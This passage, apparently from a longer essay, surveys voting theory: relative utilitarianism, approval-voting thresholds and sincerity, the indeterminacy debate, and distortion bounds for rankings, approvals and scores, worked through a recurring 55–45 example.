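Some theorists think normalization is right to ignore stakes. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), the economists Dhillon and Mertens defended the rule that normalizes everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. On this view, the normalized total is itself the standard for score voting, and it gives every voter the same maximum influence. By that standard, B is the right winner in the 55–45 example, whatever the raw totals are.

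Dhillon and Mertens derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly weakened independence, dropping its requirement that society ignore changes in the intensity of preferences. They opened with a quotation that explains why Arrow's conditions had to be weakened. If we can tell how strongly someone prefers X to Y only from how she compares them with other options, those other options have to count.

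Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, found a simpler route. They imagine a planner who satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions and ask at what rate she trades one person's prospects for another's. Suppose one person's chance of their best outcome rises by a percentage point, at the expense of their worst. By how much must another person's chance fall to leave the planner indifferent? Three conditions make the answer exactly one point:

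- The rate depends only on the preferences of the two people involved.
- The rate stays the same when people change their views only about options that everybody regards as equivalent to lotteries over the others.
- The planner treats everyone symmetrically.

The first condition stops her from giving extra weight to people because their preferences are unusual. The second stops her from discounting people whose taste she dislikes, and the third makes the remaining weights equal. The second condition is related to Arrow's independence but much weaker. It would not apply to z in Arrow's example, since nobody thinks that the worst candidate is equivalent to a lottery between two better ones. However, the proof requires more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo point out that there are probably more possible tax codes than Americans, but the 100 voters in the 55–45 example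 would need more than 600 candidates.

*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) shows the ethical assumption most clearly. It measures the strength of a preference by the difference in normalized utility, and adds one condition to Harsanyi's. If two people disagree about two lotteries, their preferences are equally strong, and everyone else is indifferent, then society should be indifferent too. Harsanyi's theorem already makes social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. If each preference has strength d, the new condition requires w₁ × d − w₂ × d = 0, so the two weights are equal. This proof doesn't strictly cover the 55–45 example either. It assumes that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference, which is impossible when two voters have identical preferences.

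Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Robbins objected to passing off such comparisons as science, but that objection doesn't apply here because Karni and Weymark openly present theirs as ethical.

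According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, writers have criticized these normalized utilities almost as often as they have proposed them. One difficulty is that people with equal capacity for happiness over a lifetime can have unequal stakes in a particular decision. Suppose a town votes one week on the library's opening hours and the next on whether to demolish a street. The street's residents may have the same capacity for happiness as everyone else, but the second vote matters far more to them than to most other people in town. Normalizing utilities separately for each vote gives the residents no more influence over the second than over the first. Equal capacity supports normalizing once, over everything that could happen to a person, and a single election covers only a small part of that.

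### An impossibility theorem for cardinal preferences

Relative utilitarianism gives up Arrow's independence condition, which would be hard to keep. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that an impossibility like Arrow's would hold even if voters reported cardinal preferences. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) proved this conjecture under one extra condition in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*.

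In Schmeidler and Kalai's setting, each person has von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the rule must produce such utilities for society as well. Only the relative positions of the options matter, so the theorem covers rules that add up normalized scores. The cardinal form of independence requires society's utilities over a subset of the options to depend only on people's relative utilities over that subset. The extra condition is continuity, which means that a tiny change in people's utilities can't cause a sudden change in society's. Schmeidler and Kalai showed that the impossibility holds with continuity and fails without it.

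Adding normalized utilities violates the cardinal form of independence for the reason Arrow's example illustrates. In the comments on the forum post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), Qiaochu Yuan explained that the rule fails because leaving out some of the outcomes changes the normalization, and found this an unsatisfying reason for a rule to fail.

The sum isn't continuous either, as an example from Börgers and Choo shows. One voter has normalized utilities of 1, 0.5 + ε and 0 for three options, and another has 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. For any positive ε, however small, society prefers the middle option, and because only relative positions matter, these totals express the same preference as 1, 2 and 1. But when ε is zero, society is indifferent among all three. In an election, this jump is what happens at a tie, and few people would reject a voting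 rule because of it. The failure of independence is more serious, because it means a candidate with no chance of winning can change the result.

### Unequal influence or dependence on the field

In the 55–45 example, suppose that the best and worst candidates anyone can imagine are 100 units of utility apart for every voter. For the smaller bloc, C is the best imaginable candidate and A the worst. The larger bloc thinks all three candidates are middling and places A at 55, B at 53 and C at 45, which preserves the gaps in the original example. On an absolute scale, its members therefore score A, B and C at 5.5, 5.3 and 4.5, if the ballot allows decimals. The table compares this use of the scale with two others.

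| How voters anchor their scores | A | B | C | Winner | Winner if C withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the best and worst candidates running | 550 | 710 | 450 | B | A |
| Everyone uses the same imagined range of 100 units | 302.5 | 561.5 | 697.5 | C | B |
| The smaller bloc imagines a range of 1,000 units and the larger bloc uses the candidates running | 955 | 872 | 450 | A | A |

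With the shared range, C wins, which is the best result by raw welfare, and the winner never changes if a losing candidate withdraws. But voters have unequal influence. A ballot from the smaller bloc separates A and C by 10 points and one from the larger bloc by only 1, so 45 voters defeat 55. Someone who wants to maximize welfare will consider that correct, but someone who thinks each voter is entitled to an equal say will not.

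But an absolute scale gives more influence to voters with more at stake only if everyone's imagined range covers the same amount of utility. This is another interpersonal comparison that ballots can't be used to check. In the last row, the smaller bloc imagines a candidate 900 units worse than A and so gives A, B and C scores of 9, 9.6 and 10. Its members still have ten times as much at stake as the others, but now they have a tenth of the influence, and A wins. Baujard and colleagues found a related problem in their French data, where longer scales gave otherwise equal voters different weights depending on how inclined they were to vote strategically.

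A relative scale avoids this but makes the result depend on which candidates run. In the first row, A's campaign has an incentive to persuade C to withdraw, and B's to keep C in the race. Karni and Weymark concede that adding an option can reverse society's ranking of the existing ones, as it can under the Borda count, and call this "arguably an unsatisfactory feature" of the rule they derived.

Not everyone agrees that violating independence is a defect. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls Arrow's insistence on independence "an unfortunate idea". The political scientist Gerry Mackie, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, pointed to the American presidential election of 2000. Independence requires that voters' opinions of Ralph Nader have no bearing on whether society preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but Nader was on the ballot and was hardly irrelevant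 in the ordinary sense. Mackie's point is a good reason to let opinions of other candidates count as evidence of how strongly voters feel. It is a weaker defence of normalization, which takes that evidence from each voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. A hopeless candidate whom everyone ranks last can therefore greatly affect the gaps between the other candidates' scores.

Officials can't fully settle what scores mean by choosing a scale. They can ask voters to give their favourite a 10 and their least favourite a 0, or print a definition beside each number, but each voter still decides privately what the ends mean. Many real voters leave part of the scale unused, and they have less influence over the result than voters who use the full range, regardless of which group cares more.

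## What an approval mark says about preferences

On a score ballot from 0 to 10, a member of the smaller bloc in the 55–45 example can place B six tenths of the way from A to C. She can't record that position on an approval ballot. Instead, she picks a threshold on her own utility scale and approves every candidate above it. Officials can learn from her marks which side of the threshold each candidate is on, but not where the threshold is.

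A sincere voter who approves B but not A prefers B to A. If she approves both or neither, her ballot doesn't show which she prefers. A voter who approves k of m candidates reveals k × (m − k) preferences between pairs of candidates, whereas a full ranking contains m × (m − 1) / 2. With three candidates, she reveals two of the three preferences if she approves one or two candidates. With ten, she reveals nine of the 45 if she approves one candidate, and 25 if she approves five. We can learn more from her ballot only if we know how she chose her threshold for approval.

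### Four possible thresholds

The most literal reading of an approval mark is that the voter would find the candidate acceptable in office. Brams and Sanver (2005) defend this reading in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, pointing out that a ranking doesn't distinguish a voter who finds only her first choice acceptable from one who could accept anyone but her last. On this reading, a candidate's total is the number of voters who find that candidate acceptable, and no voter needs to change her approvals when a rival enters or leaves the race. But a voter who finds every candidate acceptable, or none, casts a ballot that has no effect, even if she has strong preferences among them.

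She might instead treat each name as a separate vote on whether to replace the current officeholder, and approve the candidates she thinks would be better. Her approvals then depend on who holds the office. If B holds it, nobody in either bloc approves B, even though both quite like B, because approval now requires being better than B. If A holds it, the larger bloc approves nobody, because it thinks no other candidate is better than A.

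A voter could also approve everyone who is better than the average candidate. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, reports that the political scientist Samuel Merrill called such a ballot "purely sincere". In the 55–45 example, the candidates' average utility is 6 for the larger bloc and about 53 for the smaller one, so both blocs approve B. This threshold depends on which candidates are running, as normalized scores do. If C withdrew, the larger bloc's average would rise to 9 and its members would stop approving B, so A would win.

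Finally, she might approve the candidates whose utility to her is above the average for all candidates, weighted by their chances of winning. An approval then means that she would rather have this candidate for certain than accept the election's uncertain outcome. This is close to how a strategic voter would choose, and each approval reflects both her opinion of the candidates and her forecast of how other people will vote.

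The table applies the four thresholds to the 55–45 example. It assumes that B is the incumbent and that a candidate is acceptable to the larger bloc at a utility of at least 5 and to the smaller bloc at a utility of at least 70. It also assumes that everyone gives A a 45 percent chance of winning, B 50 percent and C 5 percent.

| Voters approve candidates who are | Each of 55 approves | Each of 45 approves | A | B | C | Winner |
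|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in office | A, B | C | 55 | 55 | 45 | A and B tie |
| Better than the status quo | A | C | 55 | 0 | 45 | A |
| Better than the average candidate | A, B | B, C | 55 | 100 | 45 | B |
| Better than the expected winner | A | B, C | 55 | 45 | 45 | A |

The voters' utilities are the same in every row, yet B's total ranges from 0 to 100. In the last row, the larger bloc does not approve B because its members expect a result worth 8.5 to them. They think A has a good chance of winning and C almost none, so they see little need to approve B to guard against C. Voters in all four rows are following the instruction to vote for as many candidates as they wish.

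### Voters who see only two levels

The choice of threshold matters much less if a voter has dichotomous preferences, meaning that she divides the candidates into a better group and a worse group and is indifferent within each. Any threshold between the two groups' utilities, such as her average utility, leads her to approve exactly the better group. Her marks then record her whole order of preference. They also equal her normalized utilities, which are all 1 or 0, so a longer scale would add no information.

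A voter who sorts the candidates into only two levels also has no reason to misreport. Brams and Fishburn call a ballot admissible if no other ballot does at least as well however the other voters behave and better in at least one case. They proved that the admissible approval ballots are those that include all of a voter's favourites and none of her least favourites. For this voter every candidate is one or the other, so exactly one ballot qualifies. Leaving out a candidate from the better group could let someone from the worse group win, and adding a candidate from the worse group could help that candidate win. Neither change could improve the result for her.

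If all voters are like this, approval voting also agrees with majority rule. A voter who approves both X and Y, or neither, is indifferent between them, so

approvals of X − approvals of Y = (voters who prefer X to Y) − (voters who prefer Y to X)

and X has more approvals exactly when more voters prefer X than prefer Y. Majorities therefore can't run in a circle, and the winner is the Condorcet winner unless there is a tie. Brams and Fishburn showed that no other system in which voters mark names without ranking them guarantees this. One of their examples, with 21 voters, shows how plurality voting can fail. One voter likes only a, ten like only b, and ten like a and c equally. Under approval voting, a wins with 11 votes to 10 for each rival. Under plurality, the last ten have to choose between a and c, and if two of them choose c, b wins with ten votes to nine for a.

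These strong results depend on an assumption that Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, called "contrived and empirically unlikely". Brams and Fishburn call a system strategyproof if it leaves the voter only one admissible ballot, and they themselves proved that no system of this kind is strategyproof when a voter has three or more levels of preference. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey of methods for electing committees, similarly finds that approval voting loses its protection against strategic voting when voters have finer preferences than their ballots can show.

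It is also not enough for preferences to be nearly dichotomous. The larger bloc in the 55–45 example comes close, with utilities of 10, 8 and 0. If its members approve both A and B, and the smaller bloc also approves B, B wins with 100 votes. But A is the Condorcet winner, because the larger bloc prefers A to B by 2 points, a difference its ballots don't record. Someone who cares about strength of preference may be happy to ignore such a small gap, but someone who believes in majority rule will object.

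B wins without being anybody's first choice. *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator* (Brams 1988) takes up the long-standing worry that approval voting favours bland candidates. The usual defence is that approval voting keeps out an extremist who is the favourite of a plurality but "anathema to the majority". That is a good answer in a race like the 1970 New York Senate election, but not in the 55–45 example, where B defeats the majority's favourite.

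### Several sincere ballots for one ranking

A voter who ranks m candidates without ties votes sincerely by drawing a line somewhere in her ranking and approving everyone above it. The line can go in m + 1 places, but approving everyone or no one has no effect on the result, which leaves m − 1 sincere ballots that can affect it. With five candidates she has four such ballots, as WhyDoMath's *Procedures & Applications* illustrates, and her ranking gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

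LeGrand distinguishes two kinds of sincerity. A ballot is weakly sincere if the voter approves one candidate and not another only when she prefers the first. It is strongly sincere if she also approves one and not the other whenever she has a preference between them. If she has three or more levels of preference, no approval ballot can be strongly sincere, because each candidate can only be approved or not. She can still be weakly sincere, usually in more than one way.

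In the 55–45 example, each voter has two sincere ballots, one with B and one without. A always gets 55 votes and C always gets 45, so the result depends on how many of the 100 voters approve B. If all of them approve B, B wins with 100 votes. If the 55 approve only A, A wins, since B can get at most 45. If the 55 approve A and B while the 45 approve only C, A and B tie at 55. If the larger bloc splits and all 45 voters in the smaller bloc approve B, B ties A with ten approvals from the larger bloc and wins with eleven.

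C has the highest raw welfare but cannot win with any combination of these ballots. Brams and Sanver give a general test of whether a candidate can win. It assumes that voters who rank the candidate last approve only their favourite, and that everyone else approves the candidate and all those they like better. No other set of sincere ballots is more favourable to the candidate. Here the 55 approve A and the 45 approve C, so C loses. The 45 voters' only real choice is whether to approve B as well.

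Insincere ballots are a smaller problem. Brams and Fishburn showed that with three candidates every admissible approval ballot is sincere. They also describe a four-candidate election in which one voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, while everyone else is indifferent between a and b and between c and d. If she expects one pair to finish well ahead of the other but doesn't know which, she may do best by approving a and c but not b, even though she prefers b to c. Her vote then breaks the tie in favor of a if the first pair leads, or c if the second does.

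Endriss's *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* gives a four-candidate example in which a voter who knows everyone else's ballot could gain by voting insincerely, which means skipping a candidate she prefers to one she approves. Before she votes, her second and last choices have ten approvals each, and her first and third choices have nine. If she approves her first and third choices, she creates a four-way tie, which no sincere ballot can do. She gains only if she prefers that tie both to a certain victory for her second choice and to a three-way tie without her third. She never has this preference if she maximizes expected utility and officials break ties by a fair draw.

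A voter rarely needs to misstate her order of preference, but she must still decide where to draw the line, and the definition of a sincere ballot doesn't tell her where. If a member of the larger bloc approves B, she gains protection against C but may cause A to lose to B. If she leaves B out, she risks letting C win. Niemi argued that this choice "almost begs voters to behave strategically" rather than promoting honesty. Lehtinen, in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, describes the disagreement with Brams and Fishburn as partly about what "strategic voting" means. It is rare under approval voting if it means casting an insincere ballot, but may be common if it includes choosing among sincere ballots based on how others are expected to vote.

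### Indeterminate or responsive

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, made a broader charge. They began their research expecting approval voting to improve on most other systems and concluded that it seemed worse than even plurality. In their main example, 15 voters rank three candidates:

- Six rank them A, C, B.
- Five rank them B, C, A.
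- Four rank them C, B, A.

Let w, y and z be the numbers in these three groups, in order, who approve their second choice as well as their first. The approval totals are then

A : B : C = 6 : 5 + z : 4 + w + y

Any of the three candidates can win without any voter being insincere or changing their ranking. If everyone approves only their first choice, A wins with 6 approvals to B's 5 and C's 4. If two of C's supporters also approve B, B wins with 7. If three of A's supporters approve C instead, as well as A, C wins with 7. If B gets just one second-choice approval and C gets two, all three candidates tie with 6.

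Saari and Van Newenhizen call a system completely indeterminate if some set of rankings is compatible with every possible order of finish. The 15 voters don't quite meet this definition, because they can't produce the order A, C, B without a tie. B has at least five votes and A has only six, so there is no whole number between them for C. Doubling each group removes this obstacle. They proved that such cases exist for three or more candidates under every system that lets voters choose how to award points for the same ranking. These systems include score voting, and even the Borda count if voters may leave some candidates unranked.

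The approval result can be indeterminate even when there is a Condorcet winner. In some elections, the plurality result agrees with every majority comparison, yet any approval result is still possible. This remains true if a few voters change their rankings. On standard assumptions about how rankings vary, such elections have a positive probability, although the theorem doesn't establish how large it is.

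Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that approval voting's indeterminacy is a virtue. They argued that voters express their cardinal utilities through their choice of threshold, and that this leads to better decisions. They also criticised the Borda count, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favoured, citing data from a recent election as evidence that strategic voters can easily manipulate it. Brams and Sanver later argued that voters' judgments of who is acceptable should take precedence over criteria such as electing the Condorcet winner.

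The reply is right that the theorem shows rankings alone don't determine the approval winner. Anyone who wants strength of preference to count must accept this, because two electorates with the same rankings may feel differently about their second choices and so deserve different winners. If B were worth 2 to the larger bloc instead of 8, the rankings would be the same, but voters who approve candidates above their average would give B only 45 votes, and A would win with 55. With normalized scores, the winner would also change from B to A.

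But the result can change even when the intensity of voters' preferences does not. Suppose voters compare candidates with the expected winner, and a new poll leads everyone to give A and C a 25 percent chance each and B 50 percent. Both blocs now approve B, who wins with 100. A won under the forecast in the table, yet no voter's utilities have changed. Brams and Sanver themselves acknowledge that strategic voters may not draw the line where they truthfully would, and officials cannot tell a strategic line from a judgment of acceptability.

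Even voters who ignore the polls and approve every candidate they rate above average convey intensity only roughly. With three candidates, they approve the middle one exactly when it is more than halfway from worst to best. If B were 51 percent of the way up for everyone in both blocs, all 100 voters would approve B, but sincere scores would give B 510 points and A 550.

Officials could collect both kinds of information by asking voters to rank the candidates and draw a line below the last one they approve. According to *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, Brams and Sanver introduced such ballots in 2009. In the 55–45 example, officials could then see that 55 voters prefer A to B and that as many as 100 approve B, but they would still need a rule for deciding which fact should determine the winner.

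## How much ratings, approvals and rankings leave out

Supporters of score voting say that rankings discard more information than scores do. The number of ways to fill in each kind of ballot mostly supports this claim. It is harder to say how much worse the resulting winner is for voters, because that depends on the counting method and on the voters' utilities.

### Counting the ballots

With m candidates there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 strict rankings. A scale from 0 to k allows (k + 1)^m score ballots, but adding the same number to every score on a ballot does not affect the result. Each set of equivalent ballots includes exactly one whose lowest score is 0, so the number of ballots that differ in effect is the number that contain a 0. Since k^m ballots contain no 0, that number is (k + 1)^m − k^m.

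The table also gives these numbers in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among N ballots carries at most log₂ N bits.

| Candidates | Strict rankings | Approval ballots | Scores from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 (2.6 bits) | 7 (2.8 bits) | 331 (8.4 bits) |
| 5 | 120 (6.9 bits) | 31 (5.0 bits) | 61,051 (15.9 bits) |
| 10 | 3,628,800 (21.8 bits) | 1,023 (10.0 bits) | 15,937,424,601 (33.9 bits) |

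With three candidates, an approval ballot can carry slightly more information than a ranking, but with four or more it carries less. Score ballots carry the most in every row of the table. But the number of possible rankings grows faster as candidates are added, and with 28 or more candidates it exceeds the number of possible ballots that score each candidate from 0 to 10.

These are upper limits, because a score ballot carries no more information than an approval ballot if the voter writes only 0s and 10s. Scores contain a complete ranking only if the voter gives each candidate a different score, which requires at least as many levels as candidates. Of the 61,051 ballots for five candidates, only 25,200 have no ties. Sincere voters will often produce ties because of rounding. For example, normalized utilities of 0.58 and 0.62 both become a 6, while a ranking records which of the two candidates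 the voter prefers.

An approval ballot leaves out how the voter orders the candidates they approve of, and how they order the rest. A ranking includes that order but doesn't show which candidates the voter approves of.

Counting rules then discard much of what the ballots contain. Plurality voting uses only the first name on a ranking, which with five candidates is at most 2.3 of the ranking's 6.9 bits. Score voting uses only each candidate's total, so in the 55–45 example B wins even though the score ballots show that a majority prefers A to B. A complaint about rankings may therefore apply only to a particular way of counting them.

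### What rounding costs

The 55–45 example needs no rounding, but most voters' utilities won't be whole numbers. Suppose the blocs have 53 and 47 members, and every voter places B 0.54 of the way from worst to best. With exact scores, B wins 540 to 530. On a ballot from 0 to 10, everyone has to round B down to 5, so B gets 500 and A wins.

Rounding a normalized utility to the nearest score on a scale from 0 to k changes it by at most 1/(2k). Rounding can raise the winner's average and lower the best candidate's, so the winner's average normalized utility is at most 1/k below the best candidate's. That limit is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 100. Every voter's favourite has a normalized utility of 1, so with five candidates the best must average at least 0.2, and on a scale from 0 to 10 the winner's average must be at least half the best candidate's. For approval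 voting k is 1, so the limit covers the full range of normalized utility and guarantees nothing.

Rounding errors usually do much less harm than this because they cancel out across voters. If they are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the typical error in the average of 10,000 voters is about 0.0003. They don't cancel in the 53–47 election because every voter rounds B down by the same amount. Voters who think alike about a candidate therefore need a finer scale than voters whose opinions vary.

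### How bad the winner can be

In 2006, the computer scientists Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion, a measure of what is lost when a voting rule picks a winner without access to voters' utilities. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's welfare to the winner's, across all sets of ballots and all utilities that could have produced them. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always elects the best candidate, and a distortion of 4 means that the winner's welfare may be only a quarter of the best candidate's.

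Without further assumptions, rankings give no guarantee about how the winner's welfare compares with the best candidate's. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) describes 100 voters who divide evenly between two candidates, a and b. Suppose the rule elects a. The supporters of a might have utilities of 1 for a and 0 for b, while the supporters of b have 100 for b and 0 for a, so b would have been 100 times as good. If b's supporters instead had a utility of a million for b, the ratio would be a million and the rankings would be the same. In the 55–45 example, the rules that elect A provide a welfare of 550, while C would have provided 4,500, about 8.2 times as much.

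Normalized scores don't help in the two-candidate example, although people often cite such examples against rankings. With two candidates, score and approval voting both become a majority vote, so scores, approvals and rankings all leave out the fact that one half of the electorate has more at stake.

To get a finite ratio, researchers must restrict the utilities, for example by normalizing them from 0 to 1. Exact normalized scores then have a distortion of 1 by definition, and we can ask how much worse a ranking is.

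In an election with 100 voters and five candidates, suppose four candidates have 25 first places each and the fifth, X, is everybody's second choice. If the rule elects X, the voters may value only their favourites, which makes X worth nothing. If it elects one of the other four, everybody may like X as much as their favourite and value nobody else, which gives X a welfare of 100 and the winner only 25. Any rule that must name one winner from the rankings therefore risks losing a factor of at least 4 in welfare. With m candidates, the same construction gives a factor of m − 1. Plurality voting never loses more than a factor of m, because its winner has utility 1 for at least one voter in m and no candidate's average utility exceeds 1.

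A lottery does better because it spreads the chance of winning across the candidates. Suppose the rule elects X with probability 3/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. If everybody likes X, expected welfare is 3/7 × 100 + 4/7 × 25 ≈ 57, while electing X for certain would give 100. If nobody does, expected welfare is 4/7 × 25 ≈ 14, while the best candidate would give 25. In both cases, the best candidate gives 1.75 times the lottery's expected welfare. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) presents a lottery rule whose distortion grows in proportion to √m and proves that slower growth is impossible. Lotteries that also leave voters no reason to lie must have higher distortion.

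The worst case for a ranking comes from voters who see only two levels. Any utilities from 0 to 1 are a weighted average of approval-type utilities, which are all 0 or 1, with the same order of preference. For the larger bloc in the 55–45 example,

(1, 0.8, 0) = 0.8 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 0, 0)

A ratio of two sums cannot be worse for a mixture than for its worst component, so a rule that performs well for approval-type utilities also performs well for all others. Ebadian and colleagues' √m is also the best possible growth rate for approval-type utilities alone. Approval ballots record these preferences in full, so they lose no information in the cases where rankings perform worst.

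But approval voting can also choose badly. Suppose every voter in the five-candidate election has a utility of 0.49 for X and approves only candidates above the middle of their scale. X gets no approvals and one of the others wins with 25 approvals, although X's normalized welfare is 49. If the same pattern holds with more candidates, the ratio of X's welfare to the winner's grows roughly in proportion to their number, as it does under plurality.

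### Utilities that add up to 1

Much of the research on distortion normalizes utilities differently, so that each voter's are at least 0 and add up to 1. A voter who likes five candidates equally then has a utility of 0.2 for each. Under this normalization, the best possible distortion for a rule that names one winner from rankings grows in proportion to m², where m is the number of candidates. Plurality voting achieves this because its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, each of whom has a utility of at least 1/m for that candidate. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and no candidate's average can exceed 1. With five candidates, this guarantees only that the best candidate's average utility is at most 25 times the winner's.

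Approvals can do much better if everyone uses the right threshold. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) studies elections in which all voters sort the candidates using the same threshold or thresholds. Its rule replaces each utility with the threshold just below it, or with 0 if there is none, and adds up the results. The paper mainly concerns committee elections, but its bounds also cover elections with one winner.

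| What voters report | Growth of distortion, one winner named | Growth of distortion, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | m² | √m |
| Approvals at one common threshold | m | √m |
| Positions among t common thresholds | m^(1/t) | m^(1/(t+1)) |

Their rule for naming winners guarantees a distortion of at most 2 × (2m)^(1/t) with m candidates and t thresholds. With eight candidates, that is 32 for one threshold, 8 for two and 4 for four. In the four-threshold case, the thresholds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the proof rounds each utility down to the nearest one. This at most halves any utility of 1/16 or more. Smaller utilities drop to 0, but eight utilities below 1/16 add up to less than half of a voter's total. Together, these two limits keep the distortion to at most 4.

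These thresholds are close together near the bottom and far apart near the top, whereas the steps on an ordinary score ballot are equal. Equal steps limit the difference between an exact utility and its rounded value, while steps that keep halving limit the ratio between them. The rule also assumes that every voter can make a difficult judgment that real approval ballots don't call for, such as whether a candidate is worth an eighth of the voter's total utility for the whole field.

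The table also shows why bits are a poor measure of a ballot's worth. With ten candidates, a ranking can carry 21.8 bits and an approval ballot only 10.0, yet approvals give the better guarantee when the rule must name one winner. Ebadian and colleagues report a result by Mandal and others that, apart from logarithmic factors, a rule naming one winner from m candidates needs about m/d bits from each voter to keep distortion down to d. A ranking has far more bits than that, but it uses many of them to order the voter's lower choices, such as her ninth and tenth, and none to show whether her second choice is nearly as good as her first. According to Ebadian and colleagues, adding on the order of (log m)² questions about utility to each voter's ranking is enough to stop distortion from growing with the number of candidates.

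### Voters and candidates on a map

Political scientists often picture voters and candidates as points in a space of opinions, with each voter preferring the candidates nearest to her. The best candidate is the one with the smallest total distance to the voters. Distortion here is the winner's total distance divided by the smallest total for any candidate, again in the worst case. The voting rule uses only the rankings, not the positions. Distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

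That modest assumption lowers the best possible distortion for a rule that names one winner to exactly 3, however many candidates there are. An example with two voters shows why it can't be lower. The voters disagree about candidates a and b, and the rule elects a. The voter who prefers a may be halfway between the candidates, at distance 1 from each, while the other voter is exactly at b. The voters' total distance is then 1 + 2 = 3 from a and 1 + 0 = 1 from b.

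A short proof shows that a Condorcet winner w never does worse than this. Let o be the best candidate. At least half of the voters prefer w to o. For any such voter i, w is no farther away than o, so

d(w, o) ≤ d(i, w) + d(i, o) ≤ 2 × d(i, o)

For any other voter j, the triangle inequality gives

d(j, w) ≤ d(j, o) + d(w, o)

Each of these other voters is therefore at most d(w, o) farther from w than from o. They don't outnumber the supporters of w, so we can pair each one with a different supporter i and replace the bound d(w, o) with 2 × d(i, o). These extra distances add up to at most twice all voters' total distance from o, so the total distance from w is at most three times the total distance from o.

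Not every election has a Condorcet winner, and researchers did not prove until 2020 that some candidate always achieves a metric distortion of at most 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule, Plurality Veto, that always elects such a candidate. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate who still has any, and the last candidate with points wins.

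Lotteries can improve on 3. In the two-voter election, the best lottery is a coin toss, which has a distortion of 2, so no lottery rule can guarantee less than that. Cai and colleagues found a lottery rule with a distortion of at most 2.1248 in every election, and no lottery rule can guarantee less than 2.11264. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) proved in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a suitable lottery between two candidates always beats 3, although the guaranteed improvement is extremely small. If half of the voters share a favourite, a lottery between two candidates can guarantee a distortion of 7/3. Few countries would choose their president by lottery, so 3 is more relevant to public elections.

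### How much depends on the count

The same rankings give very different guarantees under different rules. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2019) lists the known distortion figures for distances. Plurality voting and the Borda count both have a distortion of 2m − 1 for m candidates, which is 19 with ten candidates. Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most one-on-one majority contests, has a distortion of 5 for any number of candidates. A rule using the same ballots can achieve a distortion of 3.

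Rules that choose the winner by lottery can guarantee lower distortion when they use more of the information in the rankings. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) gives 4 as the best possible distortion for a lottery rule that uses only which candidate a majority prefers in each pair. The best possible distortion falls to 3 if the rule also uses the size of each majority, and to 7/3 if it uses how many voters have each order of preference among every three candidates. Complete rankings make about 2.12 possible. Changing how rankings are counted could therefore produce considerably better winners without asking voters for anything new.

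Knowing how strong voters' preferences are also helps. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) gives a general formula for elections with two candidates. If each voter reports which candidate she prefers and whether the other is more than about 2.4 times as far from her, the second answer lowers the best possible distortion from 3 to about 1.83. In the two-voter example, it would show that one voter is at b and the other is indifferent. A normalized score ballot doesn't contain this answer, so with two candidates sincere score voting has a distortion of at least 3 and no advantage over rankings.

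The small numbers in this model need some caution. We can place the 55–45 example on a map by letting each unit of utility lost be one unit of distance. Members of the smaller bloc are 100 units closer to C than to A, so A and C must be at least 100 apart. Members of the larger bloc are only 10 units closer to A than to C, so they must be at least 45 from A. The smallest distances that fit are:

| Candidate | Distance, each of 55 | Distance, each of 45 | Total cost |
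|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 100 | 6,975 |
| B | 47 | 40 | 4,385 |
| C | 55 | 0 | 3,025 |

A's total distance from the voters is now only 2.3 times C's, although C's welfare was 8.2 times A's. The voters still lose the same 3,950 units if A is elected instead of C. The ratio is smaller because the map places the larger bloc at a substantial distance from whichever candidate wins. A distortion of 3 therefore shows that rankings lose little only if distances sensibly describe what voters have to lose.

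### Approvals on the map

Pierczyński and Skowron asked how well approval voting does if each voter approves every candidate within a certain distance. The answer depends almost entirely on that distance. For any positions of voters and candidates, some choice of distances for individual voters elects the best candidate, and another choice can produce an arbitrarily bad winner. If everybody uses the same distance, the distortion depends on p, the share of voters who approve the best candidate:

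- (1 − p)/p if p is at most 1/4
- 3 if p is between 1/4 and 1/2
- (2 − p)/(1 − p) if p is at least 1/2

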